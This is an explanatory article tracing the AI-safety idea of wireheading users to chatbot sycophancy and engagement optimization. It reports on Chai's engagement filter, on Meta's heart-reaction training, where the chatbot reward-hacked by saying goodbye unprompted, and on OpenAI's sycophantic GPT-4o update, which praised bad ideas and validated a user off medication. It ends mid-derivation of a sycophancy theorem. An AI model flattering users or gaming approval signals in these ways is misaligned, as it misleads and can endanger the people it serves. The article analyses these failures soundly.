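# Engagement optimization and sycophancy as present-day analogues of AI wireheading its users

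## What would it mean for an AI to wirehead its users?

In AI safety, wireheading means producing reward or pleasure directly, without the things that reward or pleasure normally tracks. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, distinguishes two worries about it. An AI might wirehead itself by gaining access to its own reward function and setting the reward to its maximum. Or an AI told to make people happy might wirehead them, with heroin or some other means of making them feel good that leaves out much of what makes life worth living. An AI that wireheads itself could be harmless if it stopped doing anything, or dangerous if it were powerful and acted to keep anyone from interrupting it. An AI that wireheads people harms them even when it follows its goal exactly.

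For decades this worry about people was confined to thought experiments about machines nobody could build, but systems in wide use now raise it in practice. Companies train chatbots partly on people's approval of their answers. Some firms sell companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, and social media feeds show the posts most likely to hold attention first. Critics object mainly to sycophancy and engagement optimization in such systems. Sycophancy means agreeing with, validating or praising a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Engagement optimization means training a system or ranking its content to increase use, such as clicks, watch time, conversation length or return visits. Neither involves an electrode, and whether either deserves comparison with wireheading depends on what the older thought experiments claimed.

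### From the electrode to the happiness machine

The term "wireheading" goes back to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner ran on rats in the 1950s. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts that Olds noticed one rat kept returning to the place in an open field where it had received a current through an electrode in its brain. The experimenters soon built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself. Some rats pressed its lever more than 1,000 times an hour, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. *Dopamine and Beyond*, a review of this research, reports that rats will pursue such stimulation over food and water. AISafety.info repeats a stronger version of the story, in which some rats pressed until they died of hunger or thirst.

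Writers on AI took the rat as a model of a more general failure. *Wireheading*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, uses the term "counterfeit utility" for a good feeling that arrives without the things people value, as with cocaine or gambling. The entry also gives a reason, taken from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, why an AI might produce this feeling in people. Pleasure works as a person's internal gauge of how well things are going, and chemicals can move it. An AI with the goal of a high reading will move the gauge directly if that is much easier than improving the person's life.

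In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a happiness-maximizing machine as a safety measure. He rejected fixed laws for robots because a superintelligent machine could look for loopholes in them. He wanted machines whose innate emotion was love for all humans. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result as the values of a more intelligent machine, which would learn whatever behavior made people happy. Hibbard recognized that a machine that maximized average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people.

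Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the plan would be fatal. On a mailing list in May 2003, he objected that a euphoric drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine's goal. Hibbard replied that year that a truly intelligent mind would form a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, shelter, freedom and a meaningful vocation, and in which drug addiction counts as unhappiness. Three years later, Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether Hibbard's machine would tile the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard protested in June 2006 that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than any human does and that no smiley face would fool it. Yudkowsky answered the next day that "fooled" is the wrong word. An outcome looks foolish only when compared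 with what the programmers intended, and because the machine is its code, it does not check that code against their intentions.

This exchange mixes two objections, one of which is about categories. In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky tells a story, which he admits may be untrue, about a neural network that the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. The network sorted every test photograph correctly but failed in the field, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without were taken on sunny days. Labeled examples always fit many different concepts. If a young AI has never encountered a molecular smiley face, it has no label for one, so nothing in its training settles whether a molecular smiley face counts as a smile.

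Yudkowsky's other objection assumes that Hibbard's AI has a perfect smile detector. He wrote that the AI would seem to work while it was weak, since pleasing its programmers would be its only way to get smiles. With greater power it would have easier ways, and it would wire human faces into permanent smiles. This is the objection that applies to users of present systems, because the AI doesn't have to mistake anything else for a smile. It gets the real signal, but without producing what the signal used to indicate.

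The usual name for this pattern, perverse instantiation, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It means that an AI satisfies its goal in a way its programmers never intended. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who picks happiness as the final goal, and notes that justice or freedom would raise similar problems. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher John Danaher goes through Bostrom's reasoning step by step. An AI told to make people smile paralyzes their facial muscles. If it is forbidden to interfere directly with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If it is told to make people happy instead, it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centers and leaves them on in a "bliss loop".

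### Wanting and liking

Bostrom's bliss loop depends on the electrode delivering bliss, which the rat experiments may not support. Wanting is the urge to have or repeat something, liking is the pleasure it gives, and one can occur without the other. The psychologists Robinson and Berridge review the evidence in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). Berridge and his collaborators measured liking in animals by scoring facial reactions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. Researchers had long believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure, so they expected drugs that block it to weaken the reactions to sugar, but the drugs did not. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never ate or drank on their own, yet they reacted normally to a sweet solution in the mouth.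 Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food, with no sign that they liked it more.

People show the same split. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. They told the experimenter that both buttons were worthless but kept pressing the cocaine button more often.

Lever presses, then, are evidence of wanting, but not necessarily of enjoyment. The most notorious human case is ambiguous in the same way. In 1970 the psychiatrist Robert Heath put electrodes in what were then thought to be the pleasure centers of a patient known as B-19, who pressed the button over 1,000 times a session, according to the BBC's *The science of addiction*. Berridge describes the effect as intense sexual arousal, and the BBC adds a compulsion to masturbate. Both are closer to an urge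 than to contentment. According to the LessWrong entry, most forms of wireheading proposed so far would motivate people without making them happy, but there is no apparent reason why a form that gives real pleasure could not exist.

The distinction matters for present-day systems because they are optimized for different signals. Clicks and return visits resemble lever presses. A thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer is closer to liking, although it is also a button press and not a direct measure of enjoyment. A feed that people cannot put down and do not enjoy would be a serious problem, but it would not keep them in a pleasant state.

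### Would a machine that understands people do this?

Hibbard's defense contains the standard reply to all of these scenarios. In a June 2006 mailing-list exchange, he told another subscriber, Robin Lee Powell, that Powell would never switch on people's pleasure centers permanently. A superintelligence would understand human happiness at least as well as Powell did, Hibbard argued, so it would have no reason to do something that Powell could plainly see people would not want. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, later argued more pointedly that a machine too confused to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would be too confused about everything else to become dangerous.

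Powell told Hibbard that he himself cared about what people said they wanted, while Hibbard's AI cared only about what made them happy. Hibbard replied that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions, so the machine would take it into account. This does not fully answer the objection, because the machine would then treat protest as one more sign of unhappiness, which a strong enough dose of pleasure could remove or outweigh.

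Rob Bensinger, of MIRI, turned Powell's kind of answer into a general argument in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", whose title became the argument's slogan. A superintelligence might work out exactly what its makers value, but its actions would depend on its own goals. Those goals descend from whatever its makers wrote into an early version, the "seed", when neither they nor the seed understood human values well. Programmers could instruct the seed to adopt better values once it is clever enough to find them, but they would have to write that instruction using their own imperfect criteria for "better", and any flaw in the criteria would affect the revision. The machine's later intelligence could not correct the flaw, because the original code determines what goals that intelligence serves. A commenter in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a LessWrong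 discussion, applied the argument to the dopamine drip, saying that the AI would fully understand people's protests and continue anyway.

The argument assumes that programmers must spell out a goal before the machine understands anything. Large language models instead acquire a broad grasp of human concepts from text first, and their developers shape their conduct afterwards. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) argues that this change helps with a task MIRI writers had called hard, which is to produce an explicit function that tells good outcomes from bad about as reliably as an ordinary person. This requires more than an AI that understands values, since such an AI might lie or stay silent about them. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, gave sensible moral judgments openly when people asked, so developers could in principle use its successors'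 answers as that function. Models have improved greatly since, which strengthens this premise. Readers have often mistaken Barnett's argument for a cruder one, but he did not claim that MIRI had predicted AI would fail to understand values, or that GPT-4 cared about them.

Yudkowsky replied under the post that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble modeling people. He argued that getting a pattern into an AI's preferences is a separate problem from getting it into the AI's predictions, and that the complexity of human values makes the preference problem harder. Another critic compared Barnett's function to a machine that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers what is good. The machine is easy to specify, but nobody thinks it solves the problem. Defenders of Barnett found the analogy unfair because a stranger on the telephone is slow and lacks the context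 of the decision, whereas a language model's grasp of values is part of the system making the decision and could inform every step.

A comment by Vojta Kovarik reframed the dispute as a question that can be tested against evidence. Kovarik wrote that current language models do care about our preferences, and that the question is whether powerful ones would do so robustly. That would require an AI to have no competing aims, to generalize to something better than maximizing human approval, and to keep caring about those preferences as optimization pressure grows, that is, as training or selection more strongly favors high-reward responses over those the model would otherwise give.

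Barnett seems to be right that a usable judge of outcomes now exists, and his critics are right that this does not mean AI systems will act on its judgments. The difference between what a system can correctly say about people's values and what its training or ranking objective makes it do can be called the knowing-versus-optimizing gap. A language model asked whether molecular smiley faces would make people happy answers no, which counts against the prediction that AI would mistake such faces for human happiness. But this answer is only weak evidence about the gap, since human raters would also reward it. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares have since cited delusions that chatbots fed in some users as an example of the gap.

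### How approval becomes a target

Such a gap could open during a chatbot's training. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and most of its knowledge of people comes from this stage. They then train it to give responses that earn a higher reward, which is a numerical score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score stands for human approval. People compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer in each pair. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model (or preference model), to predict which responses people will rate highly. The chatbot then produces many responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce the kinds that score well.

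A reward model can encourage sycophancy even if it doesn't lack any relevant knowledge. Developers commonly build the reward model from a pretrained language model, so it should start with all of that model's knowledge, as Stephen McAleese noted in the discussion of Barnett's post. But they train it to predict ratings. If people rate a flattering answer above an accurate one, a reward model that predicts ratings well will score the flattering answer higher, and the chatbot will drift towards sycophancy.

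A recommender selects and orders the posts, videos or products that a person sees. A typical one predicts how likely the person is to click on, watch or reply to each item, combines these predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring items at the top. It learns from revealed preferences, meaning what people's clicks and choices suggest they want. Stated preferences, meaning what people say they want, affect the ranking only if the operator collects them and includes them in the score.

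### Endorsement and five conditions

An AI wireheads its users when it raises a measure of their happiness or approval by changing their state in ways they would not endorse. People endorse their own state or choice when they approve of it on informed reflection, rather than merely liking it in the moment. For example, a smoker can enjoy every cigarette without endorsing the choice to smoke. This definition is neutral on whether pleasure is all that matters. A convinced hedonist who understood the bliss loop and still chose it would endorse it, and so would not be wireheaded in this sense.

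Nobody can observe endorsement directly, but three kinds of evidence bear on it.

- **What people say beforehand.** The system has not yet worked on them, so their judgment is their own. They may, however, misjudge an experience that they have never had.
- **What they regret afterwards.** They now know the experience, but it may have changed the judge. Powell made this point against Hibbard's later proposal to reward expressions of long-term life satisfaction: the machine could latch on the "satisfaction centers" as well.
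- **What they choose when able to limit themselves.** Someone who sets a timer, installs a blocker or asks a chatbot for blunter answers gives something up to do so, which makes the choice hard to dismiss as talk. A failure to set limits proves less, because many people do not know the tool exists or find it a nuisance.

The first two depend on self-report, which can be unreliable. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) cites evidence that people sometimes construct false explanations of the emotional reasons for their choices. Any single measure can also become a new target for optimization. Hibbard revised his plan in 2004 so that people's agreement would help define happiness, and Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then mass-produce things that say yes. Evidence of endorsement is therefore strongest when it comes from something other than the signal the system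 optimizes.

A real case of an AI wireheading its users would have to meet five conditions:

1. Training or ranking optimizes the system for a signal that users give off.
2. The system raises the signal by changing the user's state instead of serving the user's aims.
3. The state is pleasant.
4. The user would not endorse it.
5. The system can tell that the user would not.

The second condition is the hardest to apply, because good help also changes how people feel. A useful test is whether the signal would have risen even if the user had not achieved their aim. For example, a user who wants a sound business plan might give a thumbs-up when the AI praises a bad one, which raises the signal even though the user still has no sound plan. The third condition excludes compulsion without enjoyment, and the fourth excludes ordinary entertainment, which people seek out and are later glad they had.

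The fifth condition connects a case to the argument between Hibbard and his critics. Hibbard expected intelligence to cure the mistake of harming people by misreading them. Researchers can check whether a chatbot made this mistake by asking it, outside the conversation, whether a given reply served the user. Most recommenders cannot answer such a question, so the test for them is whether the data they already hold, such as survey answers or a user's repeated attempts to cut down on use, is enough to predict that the user disapproves.

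## What happened when chatbots were trained on their users' approval?

Companies rarely publish the signals they train a chatbot on, but Chai Research, Meta and OpenAI have each described a case in some detail. Chai used users' behavior during conversations, Meta used heart reactions, and OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each case meets the first condition for wireheading users, because the company optimized its chatbot for a signal that came from users. Whether a case meets the other conditions depends on what else changed when the signal rose.

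### Chai Research and the length of conversations

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tested whether records of users' behavior could be used to make the company's chatbots hold their attention longer. They started from GPT-J, a freely available language model, and trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland.

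Training a reward model requires replies labeled as good or bad. Paying people to label them is slow and expensive, so the team based the labels on what users did. Under one rule, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least one more message afterward, or two in some tests. Under another, a reply counted as bad if the user pressed the button for a different reply. A third rule used the star ratings that the app requested for 5% of replies. The team then trained small reward models on up to 24 million labeled replies to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it.

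The reward model worked as a filter. Each time a user wrote a message, the chatbot produced four candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. The chatbot itself never changed. Filtering applies weak optimization pressure because it only selects among replies that the chatbot might have given anyway.

The effect was still large. The team ran A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product and compare what they do. The paper's abstract reports a gain in average conversation length of up to 70%, but the detailed results are lower. A filter that used 12 million labeled replies lengthened conversations by about 51%, and the largest gain, 54%, came from a setup that also had a better chatbot. The 70% may include a further gain of about 14% from choosing among sixteen candidate replies instead of four, but the paper doesn't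 explain the figure and still has placeholders where some numbers should be.

Retention, the share of new users who still use the app on a later day, also rose, but not in proportion to conversation length. In a thirty-day test, a filter that predicted whether the conversation would continue made conversations 24% longer and raised retention by 12%. A filter that predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another made conversations only 4% longer but raised retention by 25%. Combining both predictions raised retention most, by 30%. A company could therefore increase return visits considerably while barely lengthening conversations.

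These results don't show whether people were better off, because Irvine and colleagues did not measure well-being or ask users whether they were glad of the extra time. They assumed that users who find a chatbot's replies captivating will talk longer and come back, and they treated both as signs of enjoyment. The addiction research on wanting and liking is a reason to doubt that inference, since people can return to something they no longer enjoy. The ratings do suggest that most users were content at the time, as 84% of rated replies got the full four stars.

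The main measure also excluded the heaviest use. On one day in October 2022, 1.2% of the app's conversations exceeded 500 messages and 0.1% exceeded 5,000. Such extremes make an average unstable, so the team counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This is statistically sensible, but it removes the conversations in which compulsive use would be easiest to find.

### Meta's heart reactions

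Meta later took the same idea further by training the chatbot itself on the users' signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticize ordinary RLHF for usually relying on ratings from paid annotators, who follow the company's guidelines and may not want what users want. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and the team trained a reward model to predict those hearts.

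The researchers considered several other signals, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the mood of the user's next message, and whether the user came back the next day. They wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as positive or negative, and tied to long-term satisfaction. They tested the last of these by checking whether new users were still active in the second week. When the share of a user's first-day replies that got hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user stayed were 8% higher, which is roughly the difference between a 50% and a 52% chance of staying. The odds were 5% higher for the same increase in thumbs-up, and 7% lower for a similar increase in thumbs-down.

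Meta therefore chose hearts as its sign of approval partly because they predicted return visits. But this is only a correlation. People who take to chatbots easily may both give more hearts and stay longer, and the team's controls for first-day usage would not fully remove that difference.

Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, often in conversations that the team classed as "AI bonding", recommendations or personal writing, and often as a friendly way to end a chat. The team built a training set of a million replies, one in ten of which had a heart, to give the reward model enough examples. The model learned to score encouragement, empathy and farewells highly. It was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave a chatbot a lower score for properly refusing a harmful request, since people seldom give hearts to refusals.

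Even so, it predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of hearts. Han and colleagues suggested using the score, together with checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, to decide which new models to release.

The main experiment compared three versions of a Llama 3 model that were trained identically except for the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version also learned from a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on annotators' judgments. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

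| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The percentage gains in hearts are small in absolute terms. A 28% rise means roughly 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The 9.7% gain is also much less certain than the 28% gain. The team's margin of error for it runs from about 7 extra hearts per million replies to about 187, and the true uncertainty is probably greater, because the team treated every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

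Most visibly, replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. When a user said the day was going badly, the version trained without the heart reward ended by asking what was on the user's mind. A version trained with it left out that question, promised that tough times are temporary and added a list of resources. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

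Hearts went up while the chatbot became less helpful by annotators' standards. This suggests that the second condition is met, meaning that the signal would have risen even if users had not achieved their aims. But the helpfulness scores came from a separate set of prompts, not from the conversations in which people gave the hearts. In role-play or companionship, a warm reply may also be what the user came for. The experiment shows that training on hearts pulled the chatbot away from Meta's other goals, but it doesn't show how often the training pulled it away from what users wanted.

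The goodbyes are a clearer failure. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. The most heavily optimized version began saying goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation, and it did so repeatedly when a user typed gibberish. Even the version with the smaller heart weight once answered a greeting as if the chat were over. "Bye! Sending Love!" became the team's standard example of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

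This failure also undercuts Meta's reason for choosing hearts, which was that people who gave more of them tended to stay. Both versions trained with a heart reward asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to bring conversations to a close. Han and colleagues did not report retention for the three versions, so their results don't show whether the extra hearts produced by training still go with more return visits.

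### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By the time Meta published its experiment, OpenAI had already released a sycophantic model to the public. GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT since May 2024, owed part of its popularity to user signals. ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. People who worked on the model told the newspaper that early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. The same versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote. Some staff warned that overusing such signals could make the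 model unsafe.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of another update, which the company prepared in April 2025. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory of earlier chats and more recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

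An invented example shows how adding a signal can do this. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid reply one point above a flattering one, while users rate the flattering reply two points higher. If the ratings count for a quarter as much as the primary reward, the candid reply scores half a point higher overall. If the two count equally, the flattering reply scores one point higher, although the primary reward has not changed. OpenAI is tentative in its account about how much each change contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, report a simpler finding from inside the company, that the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

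OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions, kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tried these on a small share of users. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH did worse on what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk with a model and judge how it feels. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH did too much to prolong conversations and validated users too heavily. OpenAI wrote that its testers found the model slightly off but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite three employees who said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. In both accounts, managers chose the A/B test results over the judgment of a few specialists, which OpenAI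 later called the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and was complete the next day. Users complained almost immediately. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects examples that users reported. In one, ChatGPT praised a joke business idea for selling excrement on a stick. In another, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

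The model thus did well in a test with users but badly with the public. One likely reason is that the A/B test recorded reactions to single answers and daily habits, whereas the people who complained had noticed a pattern. A writer for Fortune (2025) asked ChatGPT for feedback on an outline and enjoyed the praise, but then began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever call an idea second-rate. The writer's enjoyment is the kind that a person stops endorsing after some thought, but this is one person's account, and the users who complained loudest may not have been typical.

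The rollback did not remove the problem entirely. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March that Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. But GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that OpenAI did not want to give up, so the company made it the default again.

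OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already treated sycophancy as a fault. The passage that Fortune quoted during the episode warns that sycophancy erodes trust, and it distinguishes helping people from flattering them or always taking their side. Agreement with the Model Spec was also one of the things OpenAI considered when it chose its reward signals. But none of the tests that a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy, although Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI therefore had a precise measure of how much users liked the model, but no equally precise measure of sycophancy to weigh against it.

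Hibbard expected understanding to prevent this kind of mistake. The people who built the model at OpenAI understood the difference between helping users and flattering them, had published it, and in some cases noticed the fault before release. The company still pursued a different objective, first when it weighted the reward signals and then when it decided to launch. A company, like a model, can therefore understand a goal and still optimize for something else. Unlike the programmers in Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's scenarios, OpenAI could correct the mistake, at least in part, because people outside the optimization loop complained and the company was free to restore an older model.

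### What companies optimize now

A company can use a signal from its users in at least three ways: to train the model, to decide which version to release, or as a business target. The GPT-4o update involved the first two. Most of the evidence since then concerns business targets, and a growth target does not by itself prove that the company trains the model on the same metric.

OpenAI's own statements are the best-documented part of the record. Just after the rollback, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that a shorter session is often a sign of success. It also wrote that it pays attention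 to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful.

The last point weakens the rest, because daily return was one of the two measures on which HH had beaten its rivals, so it had already failed once to distinguish a useful model from a flattering one. Chai's results also show that return visits can rise by a quarter while conversations hardly get longer, so a company could truthfully say that it does not pursue time spent and still be optimizing for engagement.

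Reports from inside OpenAI suggest that the pressure for growth continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who learned this from four employees, also report that a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

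In December, Altman issued a "code red" memo telling employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). The memo is the closest thing to evidence that OpenAI meant to rely more on such signals in training after the sycophancy episode. The journalists report that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now have the benefits. One person who had worked on the model described the earlier gain in engagement as a "wow" bump.

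OpenAI disputes the implication. In the longer text that Low reposted, the company says it adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence on later models, and a spokeswoman says it balances that feedback against expert review and safety systems. Both positions can be true, since making "better use" of feedback need not mean giving it more weight. The Decoder repeats a stronger claim from The Information, that engagement metrics were taking precedence in the stage of training that shapes how a model deals with users. No published document confirms this.

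Families of ChatGPT users who killed themselves or became delusional have sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting engagement ahead of safety with GPT-4o, which the company planned to retire on February 13, 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI itself has described the April update and its training signal, but the claims that it knowingly accepted harm to users for the sake of engagement, or that the model caused a particular death, are allegations. OpenAI has said it is still unclear how far AI causes such crises and whether the people affected would have become ill anyway.

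The evidence is thinner for other companies. Meta's paper shows that the company trained models on heart reactions and tested them on live users, but it describes an experiment and doesn't establish what Meta's later models are trained on. Han and colleagues did name retention and trust as signals to explore next. Character.AI, one of the best-known makers of companion chatbots, does not seem to have published anything comparable about its training, so claims about what it optimizes are inferred from its business.

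The same question arises with the personal agents that went on sale in autumn 2026, because they carry out tasks as well as talk. Meta released one of them, Muse, in September. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes it as a private agent that helps people reach their goals without waiting to be asked. In October, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to earn more per user than the company's apps. This gives Meta a strong reason to keep people using Muse, but it isn't evidence that Meta trains Muse on a particular reward signal.

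OpenAI followed later in September with Dots, agents that schedule meetings, arrange travel and write code, among other tasks (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). The company says the agents learn from user feedback (The Indian Express, *OpenAI's Dots explained*). That could mean that one person's agent remembers that person's corrections, or that OpenAI trains the underlying model on everyone's reactions. Only the second would resemble the GPT-4o update. A reporter who tried Dots for a week found that users can react to an agent's replies much as they would in WhatsApp (Exame, *Uma semana com os dots*, 2026).

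Agents could provide a better training signal than user approval. For example, whether an agent booked a flight for the right day does not depend on how pleased the user feels, so a company could train on completed tasks to counterbalance approval. Neither Meta nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly how much weight it gives to completed tasks, reactions and return visits when training these agents.

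## How does optimizing for approval make flattery more common?

The experiences of Meta and OpenAI suggest that people like flattery, so a chatbot trained on their likes flatters them more. This explanation doesn't predict how strong the effect should be. People may only slightly prefer agreement, and a language model may contain the information needed to correct a user's mistake. A theory published in 2026 describes when a slight preference still changes a chatbot's behavior and how much the model's information limits that change.

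*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user doubted a correct answer and asked if the assistant was sure, the assistants often switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. One assistant could name John Donne as the author of a poem, but discussed it as Sylvia Plath's when the user attributed it to her.

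All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the team examined what such feedback rewards. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then used a statistical model to predict from these features which reply people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. When the team optimized replies against the preference model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The data thus linked approval to flattery but did not explain why optimization would have these mixed effects.

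### From raters' choices to a reward

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces the effect from the ratings to the finished chatbot. It defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief conveyed in the user's message. A = 1 denotes a reply that agrees with the false belief, and A = 0 denotes one that corrects it. This definition excludes empty praise and mistakes that the model would make anyway.

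Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which assumes that a rater's choice between two replies depends only on the difference between their rewards, r₁ and r₂:

P(rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

The formula can also be used to calculate rewards from raters' choices. The difference between two replies' rewards equals the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first reply. If raters hypothetically picked an agreeing reply over a correction 55% of the time, the agreeing reply's reward would be about 0.2 higher, and if they picked it 73% of the time, about 1 higher.

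Shapira and colleagues measure raters' bias on a prompt by averaging these log-odds over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting reply. They prove that if raters' choices fit the formula, the reward model gives agreeing replies a higher average reward than correcting ones if and only if this bias is positive. If the choices fit only roughly, the bias must exceed a certain margin to guarantee the higher reward, and that margin grows as the fit worsens.

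Agreement can win most comparisons and still earn a lower average reward than correction, because a lopsided loss lowers the average more than a narrow win raises it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nine in ten agreeing replies each beat corrections 60% of the time, while the rest are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average reward is slightly lower than correction's.

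Raters may favor agreement because they find an agreeing reply kinder, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they hold the same misconception as the user and reward the reply that confirms it. Based on the second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. The thumbs-up ratings behind the GPT-4o update came from users rating replies to their own prompts.

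Hiring more raters will not remove a bias they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about a different source of error, raters' state while they work. Raters who work under the same conditions may err in the same direction, so a quality check that looks for disagreement among them will miss the error.

### From a reward to a changed chatbot

Training then raises the chatbot's average reward, but with a charge for straying from the base model, which here means the model before this stage of training. The quantity to maximize is

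average reward − (1/β) × (distance from the base model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The number β sets the optimization pressure, because a larger β makes straying cheaper. If the base model gives reply y with probability p(y), the chatbot that maximizes this quantity gives it with probability

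q(y) = p(y) × exp(βr(y)) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(βr) over the base model's replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore reweights replies that the base model could already give. When one reply's reward is one point higher than another's, training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by about 2.7 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 2 and 22,000 at β = 10.

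The main theorem follows quickly. After training, the share of replies that agree equals the base model's average of A × exp(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the base model's own share of agreeing replies leaves

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z

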